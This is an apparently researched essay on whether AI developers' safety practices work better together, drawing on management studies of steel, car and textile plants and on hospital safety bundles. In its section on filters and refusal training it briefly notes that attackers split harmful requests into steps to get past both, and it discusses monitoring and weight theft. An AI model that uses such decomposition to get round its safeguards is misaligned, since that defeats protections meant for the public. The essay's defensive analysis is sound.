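For some harms, though, one successful attempt is enough to cause a catastrophe, so the developer has to stop every attempt. Suppose there are ten independent attempts, and catastrophe is certain without protection. One layer that stops 80% of attempts gives an 11% chance of stopping all ten, and two independent layers give a 66% chance. The interaction is now about +45 percentage points. The same two layers are substitutes against a single attempt and complements against four or more, because stopping every attempt resembles completing every task in Kremer's model.

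Real attempts are unlikely to be equally dangerous or fully independent, and someone who gets a harmful answer from a model may still fail in the laboratory. Still, for the harms that safety frameworks treat as most serious, the calculation weakens the argument that layers are always substitutes.

A fixed limit on risk can also make two safety layers complements for a developer that wants permission to release a model, even if they are substitutes in the number of ordinary harms they prevent. If executives will release the model only when at most 5 in 100 attempts would succeed, neither layer is enough alone, because each lets 20 succeed. Both together let only 4 succeed, which meets the limit.

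### Four pairs of safety practices

The three structures can be applied to developers' practices. The relations below are inferred from how the practices in each pair work, and nobody has measured them at a developer.

| Pair | How harm gets through | Likely relation | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation and power to delay a release | A dangerous finding does not affect the release | Complements | Outsiders act on the finding, or the developer would delay in any case |
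| Weight security and safeguards | Attackers use the service or steal the weights | Complements against capable attackers | Most attackers are unable to steal weights |
| Staged release, and monitoring with rollback | Harm spreads before staff notice and reverse the release | Complements | Harm spreads slowly, or is too rare to appear in an early stage |
| Filters and refusal training | A request gets past both | Substitutes | A single success would be catastrophic |

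**Evaluation and power to delay.** In 1966 the decision theorist Ronald Howard showed how to calculate the value of information by comparing the best decision someone can make with it and without it. It follows that information has no value for a decision if the best choice is the same whatever one learns, as the textbook chapter *The Value of Information and Control* explains.

Suppose there is a one in ten chance that a new model is dangerous. Releasing a dangerous model causes a loss of 100 units, and delaying any model causes a loss of 20. Without an evaluation, the expected loss from release is 10, so a developer that weighs both losses will release the model. With a perfect evaluation, the developer can delay the model only if it is dangerous, which lowers the expected loss to 2. The evaluation and the power to delay together reduce the expected loss by 8, but neither reduces it alone.

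If the chance of danger is four in ten, release has an expected loss of 40, and the developer does better to delay even without testing. The power to delay now reduces the expected loss by 20 on its own. Adding a perfect evaluation reduces it by another 12, because the developer no longer has to delay safe models. The two practices are still complements, because the evaluation is useless unless the developer can delay.

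Weak tests, like those that left developers in doubt about biological weapons in 2025, may not help a developer make a particular choice. A test has no value for that choice if no realistic result would change it, though the test might still help with another decision, such as which filters to build.

A poor test can be worse than no test if a developer trusts it too much. A developer that was worried enough to delay might release a dangerous model after the test found nothing. In theory information never has a negative value, since one can ignore it, but people don't always weigh it correctly.

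**Weight security and safeguards.** The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on security states that developers cannot assure the safety of advanced AI without protecting models from theft. But safeguards prevent some harm even when the weights are poorly protected.

How much safeguards and weight security prevent depends on who the attackers are. Stealing weights is far harder than typing a harmful request. Suppose 95 attackers can only use the public service and 5 could also steal the weights. Safeguards alone stop 76, because the 5 capable attackers steal the weights instead. Better security alone stops none, because everyone can use the unprotected service. Both together stop 80, only 4 more than the sum of their separate effects.

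But the 5 capable attackers may be far more dangerous than the rest. If they account for half of the expected harm, safeguards alone prevent 40% of the total, security alone still prevents none, and both together prevent 80%, so the interaction is +40 percentage points. A developer worried about states or organised groups should expect a much stronger dependence between the two than one worried about amateurs.

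Before a developer releases a model, there is no public service to attack, so weight security can prevent harm without service safeguards. The two practices become alternative guards only when the developer opens the model to users.

**Staged release depends on monitoring and rollback.** If nobody looks for problems during a staged release, or nobody can reverse it, staging mostly delays harm rather than preventing it. The Frontier Model Forum describes each stage as a source of data for the next, which assumes that someone collects the data and can act on it.

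Suppose a flaw would cause 100 harms in the first month of a full release, and staff need a month to notice it. Monitoring and rollback alone would come too late to prevent any of them, and a staged release without monitoring would only postpone them. If staff use both and give a tenth of users access in that month, 10 harms occur before they withdraw the model. The combination therefore prevents 90 harms that neither would prevent alone, an interaction of +90.

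If the flaw causes 10 harms a month for ten months, monitoring and rollback prevent 90 even after a full release. Adding a staged release prevents 9 more, and the interaction shrinks to +9. Staging therefore matters most when harm spreads faster than staff can detect it.

Both calculations assume that staff notice the flaw as quickly among a tenth of the users as among all of them, which may not be true. A problem that affects one user in 10,000 is unlikely to appear in a trial with 1,000, and vetted testers may not behave like people who want to misuse the model. Rollback is also incomplete, because withdrawing a model does not take back instructions that someone has already copied.

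**Filters and refusal training.** A harmful request to a hosted model has to get past both the model's refusal training and any filters around it, so better refusal training leaves less for the filters to catch. This pair is an exception to the middle version of the bundle claim, at least where the total harm is the sum of separate harms.

Safeguards probably don't fail independently. The Frontier Model Forum notes that attackers can defeat refusal training by breaking a harmful request into steps, and that the same method works against filters built by prompting a language model. Such a filter may be another copy of the model it protects. Simple rules, or probes that read a model's internal activity instead of its text, might share fewer weaknesses with the model, but a developer would have to test the combination to know. The Forum recommends testing safeguards both separately and together,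 since a combination can have weaknesses that none of its parts has alone.

A safety practice can partly replace one practice and depend on another. Monitoring that blocks requests immediately adds a layer of protection alongside filters and partly replaces them, but monitoring that alerts staff to a pattern of abuse depends on their response. A developer that drops monitoring because its filters are good may keep most of its protection against individual requests but lose its ability to respond to a campaign of abuse.

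### When a developer publishes the weights

Some developers let anyone download a model's weights. This has benefits, including for safety research, because outsiders can study and adapt the model without permission. It also changes which safety practices can work. The developer cannot withdraw downloaded copies, see how people use them or force users to install a repaired version. Users can also remove the model's safeguards. Securing the weights protects the developer's choice of whether to publish them, but has no purpose for that model once they are published.

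Testing before release is a substitute for monitoring and rollback, so it becomes more valuable without them. Suppose tests lead a developer to fix 80% of dangerous flaws before release, while monitoring and rollback would deal with 80% of those that remain. For a hosted model, testing raises the share of flaws dealt with from 80% to 96%, a gain of 16 points. For a published model, monitoring and rollback contribute nothing, so the same tests add 80 points, five times as much.

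A developer that publishes weights also needs different tests, which show what the model can do after a hostile user has retrained it and removed every safeguard. The results matter only if someone can still decide against publication, because the developer can't control access afterwards. A developer might offer a hosted version first, watch how people use it and publish the weights later. This keeps some of the benefit of a staged release, although hosted use won't reveal everything that people could do with the weights.

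For a hosted model, a developer might sensibly combine weight security, filters, monitoring, staged access and rollback. For a published model, it would rely more on rigorous testing, authority to withhold the weights and trying to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. The Frontier Model Forum describes filtering such knowledge out of the training data, but warns that users can put it back by training the model further or including the knowledge in a request. Developers can also publish filters for others to run, as Meta does with Llama Guard. These filters help companies that build legitimate products with the model, but don't stop a user who leaves them out.

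Both sets are coherent because their parts suit the way the developer releases the model, but they are not necessarily equally safe. With a hosted model, monitoring and rollback give the developer a second chance to deal with a flaw that testing missed. With published weights, the 20% of flaws that remain after testing are in every copy, and the developer has to depend on other people to limit the damage.

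## Do management practices work better together?

Reasoning about how attacks and accidents unfold can suggest which safety practices depend on each other, but measuring how strongly they do requires data. Economists and management scholars have collected such data on ordinary companies since the late 1980s. A single industry can have dozens of similar plants, and researchers can measure each plant's performance by its monthly output. Much of this research covers staff management practices such as bonuses, teamwork and training. Even with good data, researchers have struggled to tell whether practices depend on each other or well-run companies simply tend to have them all.

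### Two tests and the problem of good managers

The adoption test checks whether organisations that have one practice also tend to have another. It relies on the prediction that firms that choose well will usually have both of two complements or neither. The performance test checks whether organisations with both practices do better than the separate effects of the two would predict. Researchers usually fit an equation such as:

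output = a + b × A + c × B + d × (A × B)

Here A is 1 if a firm has practice A and 0 if it doesn't, and B works the same way. The number a is the output of a firm with neither practice, b and c are what each practice adds alone, and d is the interaction.

Both tests can give wrong results when firms differ in ways that researchers can't see. Suppose there are 100 firms, and each would produce 100 units with neither practice. In 80 ordinary firms, each practice adds 10 units, and managers toss a coin to decide whether to adopt each one. The other 20 firms have unusually good managers, who adopt both practices and gain 25 units from each. No firm gains more from one practice because it has the other.

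| Practices in place | Ordinary firms | Firms with good managers | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| Only A | 20 | 0 | 110 |
| Only B | 20 | 0 | 110 |
| Both | 20 | 20 | 135 |

Of the firms with A, 67% also have B, compared with 50% of the firms without A. The performance test gives an interaction of 135 − 110 − 110 + 100 = 15. Both results suggest that A and B are complements, although the true interaction is zero.

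Athey and Stern (1998), in *An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design*, analysed this problem in general. In their model, firms choose their own practices, and each practice's costs and returns vary between firms in ways that researchers can't fully observe. The direction of the error depends on whether the practices are complements and on how the unobserved returns are related. In the example, the firms that gain most from A also gain most from B. Athey and Stern also show that several methods can be biased in the same direction, so agreement between the two tests is weaker confirmation than it seems.

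The error can also hide real complements. Suppose firms with neither practice produce 100, A and B normally add 10 each, and combining them adds another 10, so firms with both produce 130. But the firms with only one practice chose it because it suits them unusually well, so they gain 20 from it and produce 120. The performance test then gives 130 − 120 − 120 + 100 = −10, which makes the complements look like substitutes.

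A firm's surroundings can mislead researchers in the same way. Masschelein and Moers (2020), in *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices*, use the example of letting middle managers make decisions and rewarding them according to accounting figures. Suppose an uncertain market makes delegation more useful and accounting-based rewards less useful. Firms that choose well will then delegate more and use these rewards less in uncertain markets, so the practices will look like substitutes even if they do not interact. Researchers can correct for this by measuring the uncertainty, but in the performance test they must allow it to change the value of each practice. Most accounting studies only allow it to change profit directly.

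The adoption test also works best when managers choose well, whereas the performance test works best when many of them choose badly. If every firm has the best combination for its circumstances, researchers have no poor combinations to compare it with. Masschelein and Moers simulated samples of firms to see how much this matters. The adoption test rarely found an interaction that wasn't there, as long as researchers in the simulation had measured the firms' surroundings, and it could detect a real one even when most choices were far from the best. The performance test gave too many false positives however well managers chose. Factors that researchers hadn't measured distorted both tests, but the adoption test less.

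Athey and Stern's remedy is to estimate firms' choices and the effects of those choices together, using something that changes the appeal of one practice and is unrelated to the hidden differences. Klein (2007), in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*, noted that their paper contains no data but that other researchers had taken up the method. Küng, Hong and Yang (2020), in *Complementarity of Performance Pay and Task Allocation*, applied a remedy of this kind using regional differences in how steeply income tax rises with income. A steep tax takes more of a good year's bonus, which makes performance pay less attractive, but it has no obvious direct effect on who makes decisions about daily tasks. They found that performance pay and decentralised decisions are complements. The result depends on the assumption that regions with steep taxes do not differ in some other way that affects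 how firms are organised.

### Steel finishing lines

*The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1997), one of the most influential performance studies, covers 36 steel finishing lines owned by 17 American companies. Operators on these lines unroll coils of thin steel sheet, weld them end to end, and treat the moving strip for products such as car bodies. Seven or eight people run most of the lines. Because the lines make the same product with very similar machines, many of the unmeasured differences that complicate other studies are small.

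Ichniowski and Shaw (1995), in *Old Dogs and New Tricks*, report that the team visited 45 of the roughly 60 lines of this kind in the United States, for one to three days each. They interviewed managers, operators and union representatives, and checked personnel files and union contracts. The 36 lines that supplied operating data provided 2,190 monthly observations, a little more than five years per line.

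The researchers measured productivity by uptime, the share of scheduled time that a line is running, which averaged 92%. They used four statistical procedures to rank the lines from least to most innovative, based on 26 staff practices. All four produced nearly the same groups, which the researchers called systems.

| System | Typical practices | Share of lines, January 1992 | Estimated uptime | Gain over traditional lines |
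|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional | Narrow jobs, close supervision, almost no innovative practices | 17% | about 88% | – |
| Some innovation | Regular communication with managers, formal teams with few active members | 42% | 90.5% | 2.4 points |
| Much innovation | Also regular training and wide participation in teams | 31% | 91.6% | 3.6 points |
| Full system | Also careful hiring, broad incentive pay, job rotation and job security | 11% | 94.2% | 6.2 points |

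Ichniowski and Shaw used one line's cost data to estimate that moving from the traditional system to the full one would bring in about $173,000 a month, after subtracting the direct costs of the practices.

The rising uptime in the table could also come from independent practices whose gains add up. The evidence that the practices are complements is in Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi's 1995 draft of the same study, which reports that adopting an individual innovative practice in isolation had no effect on productivity, whereas adopting a coherent system of practices had a large effect.

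But lines with only part of the system also improved. Those with some innovation got 39% of the full improvement, and those with much innovation got 58%. The steel study therefore supports the middle version of the bundle claim for these practices, but not the idea that a firm needs the whole set to benefit at all.

The researchers could partly check whether better-run lines had simply adopted more practices. For lines that changed systems during the study, they compared performance before and after the change, with the same workers and equipment. The gains from the two intermediate systems were almost unchanged, at 2.5 and 3.5 points. But no line moved into the full system during those years, so the 6.2-point estimate comes only from comparing different lines, after adjusting for their machinery, age and steel quality.

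The before-and-after comparison has a weakness too, because older lines mostly changed their practices when the plant was under threat of closure, often with new managers. Fear of closure or a better manager could raise uptime without any new practice. Ichniowski and Shaw report that on their visits they found no other change at the same time that could explain the gains, but their own account of why old lines changed suggests at least these two.

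Their explanation of how the practices support each other makes the result more believable. Operators often know how to improve a line, but they may keep quiet if their idea could put them or a colleague out of work. Job security therefore makes problem-solving teams more useful. A group bonus tempts individuals to leave the work to others, so it works better with careful hiring and regular meetings where members can see what everyone contributes. *Insider Econometrics* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 2009), a later survey, describes follow-up research which found that workers on lines with innovative systems had far more contact with each other while solving problems.

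The lines also roughly passed the adoption test. In January 1992 the 36 lines used only nine combinations of the main practices, and four of them covered about two thirds of the lines. Partial adoption was still common. *The Effects of Human Resource Management Systems on Economic Performance* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 1999) compared 41 American and Japanese steel lines. The Japanese lines shared a system, while most of the American plants had one or two of its features.

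A practice that helps one plant may do little for a similar one. Ichniowski and Shaw's *Insider Econometrics* also describes research on 34 production lines in minimills, which melt scrap and roll it into bars. The lines all used the same basic process, but some made simple reinforcing bars and others made intricate shapes. By the end of the study, all the lines with the most complex products had problem-solving teams, compared with 23% of those with the simplest. Teams also raised productivity more on the complex lines, where there were more problems to solve. A researcher who ignored the products could have attributed this difference to management, or to some other practice that complex lines also happened to use.

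### Car plants and personnel software

MacDuffie (1995), in *Human Resource Bundles and Manufacturing Performance*, used a survey of 62 car assembly plants around the world from 1989 and 1990. MacDuffie gave each plant three scores instead of sorting the plants into systems. The scores measured how far the plant organised its work around teams, its staff policies such as training and performance-related pay, and how little spare stock and repair space it kept. Small stocks save money, but a faulty part then stops production quickly, so the plant needs workers who can find and fix problems themselves.

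Plants that scored highly on all three were more productive and made cars with fewer defects than traditional mass producers. MacDuffie also multiplied the scores together, in pairs and all three at once, and the multiplied scores predicted performance better than the separate scores did. This tests the combined effect on performance more directly than comparing high-scoring plants with traditional ones. But MacDuffie surveyed each plant only once, so unmeasured differences in management could still explain part of the result.

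Aral, Brynjolfsson and Wu (2012), in *Three-Way Complementarities*, used eleven years of data on 189 firms to study three practices: performance pay, analysis of personnel data, and software for managing staff records. A firm that wants to pay for performance has to measure it, and the software supplies data that are useful only if someone analyses them. Firms with performance pay and personnel analysis were the most likely to adopt the software, as the adoption test predicts. According to NYU Stern's *Research Highlights*, firms with all three practices also had larger productivity gains than firms that used only one or another. In their earlier version, *Testing Three-Way Complementarities* (2009), the software had little benefit when a firm adopted it alone.

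Aral and colleagues found that productivity rose when firms started using the software, sometimes years after they bought it. If successful firms had simply spent spare money on software, productivity would already have been rising when they bought it. The timing is therefore good evidence against reverse causation. But firms may retrain staff or reorganise work in the same month they start using the software, and timing cannot separate those effects from the software's.

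Performance pay can make existing staff work harder, or it can attract more capable people. In the earlier version, the interaction came entirely from attracting more capable people. So even where three practices depend on each other, the reason may not be the one managers had in mind when they introduced them.

Lokshin, Carree and Belderbos (2007), in *Testing for complementarity and substitutability in the case of multiple practices*, warn that researchers studying three or more practices have drawn conclusions from potentially biased estimates of one pair at a time. They propose testing all the conditions for supermodularity together.

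### An experiment with the whole package

Random assignment deals with the problem of good managers, because chance decides which firms receive help. For *Does Management Matter?* (2013), Bloom, Eifert and colleagues arranged free consulting for large textile firms in India. The consultants recommended 38 practices, including regular loom maintenance, records of quality defects and stock tracking. In 14 plants, they spent a month on diagnosis and four more months helping managers introduce the practices. Six control plants received only the diagnosis.

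Productivity in the treated plants rose by 17% in the first year, as quality and efficiency improved and inventories fell. Within three years, the firms that received the full help had opened more plants. This is strong evidence that better management raises productivity, and that some firms fail to adopt practices that would be profitable.

The experiment does not show that the practices are complements. The consultants offered all 38 together, so the experiment compares plants that had many of the practices with plants that had few. If ten of the practices each raised productivity by 1.7 points and none affected any other, the result would still be 17%. To measure an interaction, the researchers would have needed two more groups, one given only the quality practices and one given only the stock practices, to compare with plants that received both or neither. Testing every interaction among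 the 38 is not feasible, since they form 703 pairs and about 275 billion possible combinations.

Even in an experiment with all four groups, some plants will ignore the advice they receive or follow only part of it. Kim shows that when people do not fully comply, a common way of estimating whether two treatments are complements can often be biased.

Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2020) went back to the plants in 2017 and reported the results in *Do Management Interventions Last?* The treated plants had dropped about half of the practices they had adopted in the experiment. Important reasons were that plant managers had left and directors had little time. But the firms had spread many of the practices to their other plants, and the treated plants still outperformed the control plants.

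If every practice had been necessary for the others to work, dropping half of them should have removed most of the benefit. The lasting advantage is therefore evidence against the strong version of the bundle claim in these plants. It is much weaker evidence about the middle version, because the practices that survived were not a random selection. Managers may have dropped the ones that were least useful to them, or kept small groups that belonged together.

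A randomised experiment also gives the average effect across the firms in it, while a manager wants to know the effect in one particular firm. Ichniowski and Shaw use this point to argue for detailed studies within one industry. In the minimills, for example, an average would have understated the effect of teams on the complex lines and overstated it on the simple ones.

### What the reviews found

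Ennen and Richter screened 1,413 papers, most of them from 80 leading journals, to find their 73 empirical studies, published between 1988 and 2008. In 44 of the studies, researchers looked for interactions between two or three particular factors. The results were mixed, especially for policies, practices and structures. They were somewhat better for resources such as knowledge or technology. In the other 29, researchers compared whole systems, as in the steel study. Almost all of these studies found that organisations with the complete system did better.

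Ennen and Richter conclude that complementarity is a property of whole systems, but the near-unanimous results for systems may partly reflect an easier test. Studies of whole systems often compare thorough organisations with careless ones, and the thorough ones should perform better even if their practices are independent. A study of one pair supports complementarity only if it finds a positive interaction, which is harder to show.

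Both explanations could be true. The steel researchers studied single practices as well as systems, and MacDuffie estimated interactions directly. But none of the 73 studies was an experiment, and almost all of them measured organisations at a single time. The mixed group is more relevant to the middle version of the bundle claim, which is about pairs of practices.

More recent research has not settled the matter. Masschelein and Moers looked at accounting studies that followed a widely used 2013 guide to the performance test and found only two that correctly allowed the value of each practice to vary with the firm's surroundings. Some of the interactions reported in the other studies may be real, but they could also reflect differences in those surroundings.

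### From output to rare harm

Management research is more useful for showing how to study whether AI developers' safety practices work better together than for predicting the answer. When a steel line stops for an hour, it loses an hour of output, and the researchers could see that loss in the monthly figures. Severe harm from an AI model is much rarer than a stopped line. If each of twelve developers had a 1% chance of a severe accident each year, researchers would expect about one accident every eight years, far too few to test how combinations of practices affect accident rates.

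Developers can measure smaller things much more often, such as the share of jailbreaks that succeed or how long staff take to stop a group of abusive accounts. These could serve as outcome measures, as uptime did in the steel study. But uptime is closely tied to what a steel company earns, and nobody knows how closely success against test attacks is tied to preventing a catastrophe.

The steel practices supported each other for reasons that depended on what workers were willing to do, and those reasons also apply only in part to AI safety. They could plausibly apply to safety practices that rely on staff speaking up. An employee who finds a dangerous flaw may hesitate to report it if the report would delay a release and damage their career. Protecting staff who raise concerns could then make evaluations and incident response more useful. The same reasoning doesn't extend to filters and refusal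 training, which don't depend on an employee's willingness to report a problem.

The problem of good managers is likely to be worse among AI developers, which differ greatly in money, talent and the models they train. Adoption is also harder to interpret than it was in steel, where researchers measured the uptime that companies wanted to increase. Safety practices that often appear together may be complements in improving a developer's reputation but substitutes in preventing harm, meaning that each prevents less harm when the others are in place.

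For technical safeguards, a developer could avoid much of this difficulty by running its own experiment. It could send the same attacks to a model with both refusal training and filters, with only refusal training, with only filters, and with neither. Because the developer would set up all four versions, differences between companies could not distort the comparison. The experiment would measure how the safeguards interact against those attacks, though the interaction might be different against attackers who adapt. A developer cannot easily do the same for governance, because it would have to decide at random whether executives could stop the release of a dangerous model.

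## Do safety measures in hospitals and industry work only as a set?

Hospitals are a closer comparison than steel plants because they record harm itself, including infections, complications and deaths. They also deliberately group safety measures into care bundles, which are short lists of practices, each supported by some evidence, that staff carry out together for every patient in a given situation. Some hospitals count a patient's care as correct only if staff completed the whole list. A bundle might work because its practices strengthen each other, or because a list helps busy staff remember more of the steps.

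### Catheter infections in Michigan

Doctors in intensive care often insert a central venous catheter, a tube that ends at or near the heart. Bacteria can enter the blood through the catheter, and in the mid-2000s the resulting infections may have caused up to 28,000 deaths a year in American intensive-care units.

Pronovost, Needham and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, studied a bundle of five practices in 103 ICUs, nearly all in Michigan. Staff had to wash their hands, use full protective barriers while inserting the catheter, clean the patient's skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine, avoid inserting the catheter in the groin if possible, and remove catheters that patients no longer needed.

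Before the programme, the median unit had 2.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days (days on which a patient had a catheter). The median fell to zero within three months and stayed there for the remaining 15 months of the study. The average fell from 7.7 to 1.4, and the overall reduction, estimated with a statistical model, was 66%.

The study had no control group. Every team wanted to join the programme and choose when to start, so the researchers could not assign units at random. Almost half of the units supplied no figures from before the programme, although the results were similar among those with complete data. According to *Explaining Matching Michigan*, later research with control groups suggested the effect was probably real. In one randomised trial outside Michigan, hospitals using the programme improved faster than the general trend.

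It is much less clear which part of the programme led to the improvement. Besides a list of five practices, the units got a cart with all the supplies, a checklist, regular reports of their own infection rates and a separate programme to improve safety culture. Staff stopped colleagues who skipped a step, except in emergencies. *Optimising the community-based approach to healthcare improvement* adds that each team included a senior manager as well as a doctor, a nurse and an infection specialist. The antiseptic was also new to many of the hospitals. Only 19% had included it in their catheter kits before the researchers wrote to their chief executives, and 84% stocked it six weeks later.

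Pronovost and colleagues could not evaluate the five practices separately, and nobody observed how often staff followed them. If the fifth practice had led staff to remove many catheters sooner, total catheter-days should have fallen, but they hardly changed. The researchers did not record how long each patient had a catheter, so more patients may have received catheters for shorter periods. If that did not happen, most of the improvement probably came from the other four practices.

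There is little reason to expect the five measures to depend strongly on one another. Some bacteria come from the hands of staff and some from the patient's skin. Bacteria do not switch routes when one is blocked, so washing hands helps even if nobody cleans the skin. Early removal may even substitute for clean insertion. Suppose a unit has 8 infections a year, early removal alone would prevent 2, and clean insertion alone would prevent 4. If each still prevents the same share when combined, 3 infections remain, so the two together prevent 5 rather than 6, an interaction of −1.

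The measures used alongside the checklist show the dependence more clearly. A nurse who notices a skipped step prevents nothing unless the doctor has to stop, just as monitoring at an AI developer prevents little if nobody responds. The Michigan hospitals introduced the checklist and the authority to stop a procedure at the same time, so the study can't show what either would have achieved alone.

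A single measure can also make a large difference. *Implementation of 2% Chlorhexidine Bathing to Reduce Healthcare-Associated Infections* describes an intensive-care unit that began washing patients with the same antiseptic. Bloodstream infections linked to catheters fell from 1.18 per 1,000 to zero during the intervention, then rose to 0.72 afterwards. This was another comparison over time, and the unit presumably already had other precautions in place. Still, it shows that a hospital can see a large change after adding one measure rather than a new package.

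### Three studies of surgical checklists

In 2008 the World Health Organization published guidelines for safer surgery, and researchers turned them into a 19-item checklist. The surgical team goes through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. The items include confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics in time and counting sponges. Team members also introduce themselves and discuss what might go wrong.

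*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of a checklist at eight hospitals in eight countries. It compares 3,733 patients before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with a major complication fell from 11% to 7%.

The researchers also tracked six of the safety measures and recorded whether each patient received all six. If the measures worked only as a set, the hospitals that moved closest to completing it should have improved most.

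| Hospital | Patients who got all six measures, before → after | Patients with complications, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.1% → 94.2% | 11.6% → 7.0% |
| 2 | 3.6% → 55.3% | 7.8% → 6.3% |
| 3 | 30.8% → 51.0% | 13.5% → 9.7% |
| 4 | 67.1% → 63.7% | 7.5% → 5.5% |
| 5 | 0.0% → 0.0% | 21.4% → 5.5% |
| 6 | 1.4% → 18.1% | 10.1% → 9.7% |
| 7 | 46.7% → 92.1% | 12.4% → 8.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% → 51.7% | 6.1% → 3.6% |

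There is no such pattern. Hospital 5 improved by far the most, though none of its patients received all six measures. Staff there recorded an airway check for 6% of patients before the checklist and for none afterwards, but they raised the share of patients who got antibiotics correctly from 30% to 96%. Surgical wound infections fell by 17 percentage points, enough to account for the whole fall in complications. The missing airway check may have mattered little, because only a tenth of the patients there had a general anaesthetic.

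This is good evidence against the strong version of the bundle claim, at least for these six measures. It is weaker evidence about the middle version, because eight hospitals are few and the other 13 items on the checklist could have interacted in ways that nobody measured. Hospital 1 improved although its score on the six measures did not change, so something else must have helped, possibly the team discussions, the knowledge that researchers were watching, or chance.

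Results in Ontario were much less encouraging. From 2010, the province required its hospitals to report publicly on their use of surgical checklists, and they reported using one in nearly every operation. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared a three-month period before 101 hospitals introduced checklists with one after, each covering more than 100,000 procedures. The death rate fell from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant.

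*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, 2010) evaluated a programme in American veterans' hospitals that combined checklists with team training. Each hospital spent two months preparing, then closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, nurses and anaesthetists could train together. They practised challenging each other over safety risks and holding briefings guided by a checklist. Coaches followed up by telephone four times over the next year.

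| Hospitals | What they introduced | Deaths before | Deaths after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues: 8 pilot hospitals | Checklist, with help from the researchers | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Urbach and colleagues: 101 in Ontario | Checklist, under a reporting rule | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Neily and colleagues: 74 trained hospitals | Checklist and team training | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Neily and colleagues: 34 hospitals not yet trained | No programme yet | 1.5% | 1.4% |

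One could read the table as a case of complementarity, in which a checklist does little unless the team has learned to speak up. The mechanism is plausible. Neily and colleagues suggest that a briefing requires more active participation than a checklist alone sometimes gets, and teams told them that briefings had caught problems, such as a patient taking blood thinners. Deaths also fell further the longer a hospital had been in the programme, by about 0.5 per 1,000 operations for each additional quarter.

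But the studies do not show that training makes a checklist more effective. The veterans' hospitals introduced the checklist and the training together, and the study had no group with only one of them. The results could look the same if training saved lives by itself and the checklist added nothing.

Differences in study design could also explain much of the gap. Deaths fell by 18% in the trained veterans' hospitals and 7% in the untrained ones, a reduction about two and a half times as large. But the trained hospitals began with a higher death rate, and both groups ended at 1.4%. Hospitals with an unusually bad year tend to do better the next year whatever they change. When Neily and colleagues compared hospitals with similar starting points, the decline in deaths was still about 50% greater in the trained group.

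Ontario's result on deaths also doesn't rule out an effect as large as the one in the veterans' hospitals, because its margin of error ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. It does rule out the halving of deaths seen in the eight pilot hospitals, but those hospitals started with a higher death rate, and the decline at the four in rich countries, from 0.9% to 0.6%, was not statistically significant either.

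Weak compliance is the remaining explanation, and people easily confuse it with complementarity. If a nurse ticks every box after the operation, the hospital has completed the checklist without following it, so the result can't show whether the practice needs others to work. Ontario hospitals reported near-universal use of the checklist, but those reports don't show how often this happened. In the pilot hospitals, where researchers tracked the six measures, staff completed all of them for only 57% of patients even with the checklist in place.

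Training could still matter by getting teams to use the checklist instead of only filling it in. If so, a regulator who can order hospitals to adopt a checklist, but can't order surgeons to listen, would achieve more with that order where teams are trained. The two policies would be complements for the regulator, even if a checklist that a team actually uses works equally well with or without training. A trial could measure this by comparing hospitals given the checklist, the training, both or neither, but none of the three studies was designed that way.

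### New York's compulsory sepsis bundle

Sepsis is a life-threatening condition that can follow an infection. In 2013 New York began requiring hospitals to follow a protocol for it. Within three hours, staff had to take a blood sample to identify the bacteria, give antibiotics that work against many kinds of bacteria, and measure lactate, a substance in the blood that can indicate dangerously poor circulation. Within six hours, they also had to give the sickest patients a large dose of intravenous fluid, and drugs to raise their blood pressure if it stayed too low.

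The state ordered hospitals to have a protocol and to report when each patient received each treatment and whether the patient survived. Officials checked records at a random tenth of the hospitals. Even so, the share of patients who got the three-hour bundle on time ranged from 53% to 97% between hospitals.

*Time to Treatment and Mortality during Mandated Emergency Care for Sepsis* (Seymour, Gesten and colleagues, 2017) used these records to study 49,331 patients at 149 hospitals. The records gave a time for each element, so the researchers could look at each one separately.

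| What staff completed later | Change in the odds of death per hour of delay |
|---|---|
| The whole three-hour bundle | +4% |
| Antibiotics | +4% |
| Blood sample | +4% |
| Intravenous fluid | +1%, not statistically significant |

Giving antibiotics faster was associated with fewer deaths about as strongly as completing the bundle faster, while giving fluid faster made no clear difference. Lactate measurement showed a similar pattern to the blood sample. Neither test treats anyone, so their link with survival has to be indirect. A lactate result can alert doctors to a patient in danger, which would make the test a complement to the treatment that follows. But a quick blood sample may also simply be a sign of a quick team, which is the same problem as with good managers.

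Seymour and colleagues also tested an interaction directly, which is rare in research on care bundles. They asked whether the effect of an hour's delay in antibiotics depended on how quickly the patient got fluid, and found no sign that it did.

The finding is weak evidence against the middle version for this one pair. Doctors tend to give fluid first to the patients who are most likely to die, which could hide a real benefit from speed. The test also compared odds, and two treatments can affect the odds independently yet interact in the number of lives they save. The researchers included only patients who had received all three elements of the first bundle within 12 hours, so they measured the effect of delay and didn't test the bundle claim, which is about leaving elements out.

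Kahn (2019), in *Association Between State-Mandated Protocolized Sepsis Care and In-hospital Mortality*, examined whether the rule itself saved lives by comparing New York with states that had no such rule. The study covered about a million admissions to 509 hospitals in New York and four other states, according to Physician's Weekly (2019). The death rate among sepsis patients fell by 4.3 percentage points in New York, to 22%, and by 2.9 points in the other states, to 19.1%, according to ContagionLive's *New York State Sepsis Regulations Cut Mortality Rates*.

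The rule therefore probably helped, by about 1.4 percentage points before any adjustment. New York started with a worse rate, about 26% against 22%, and had more room to improve. For this reason, Kahn warned that the result might not carry over to other states. As a share of the starting rate, the two declines are closer, at 16% and 13%.

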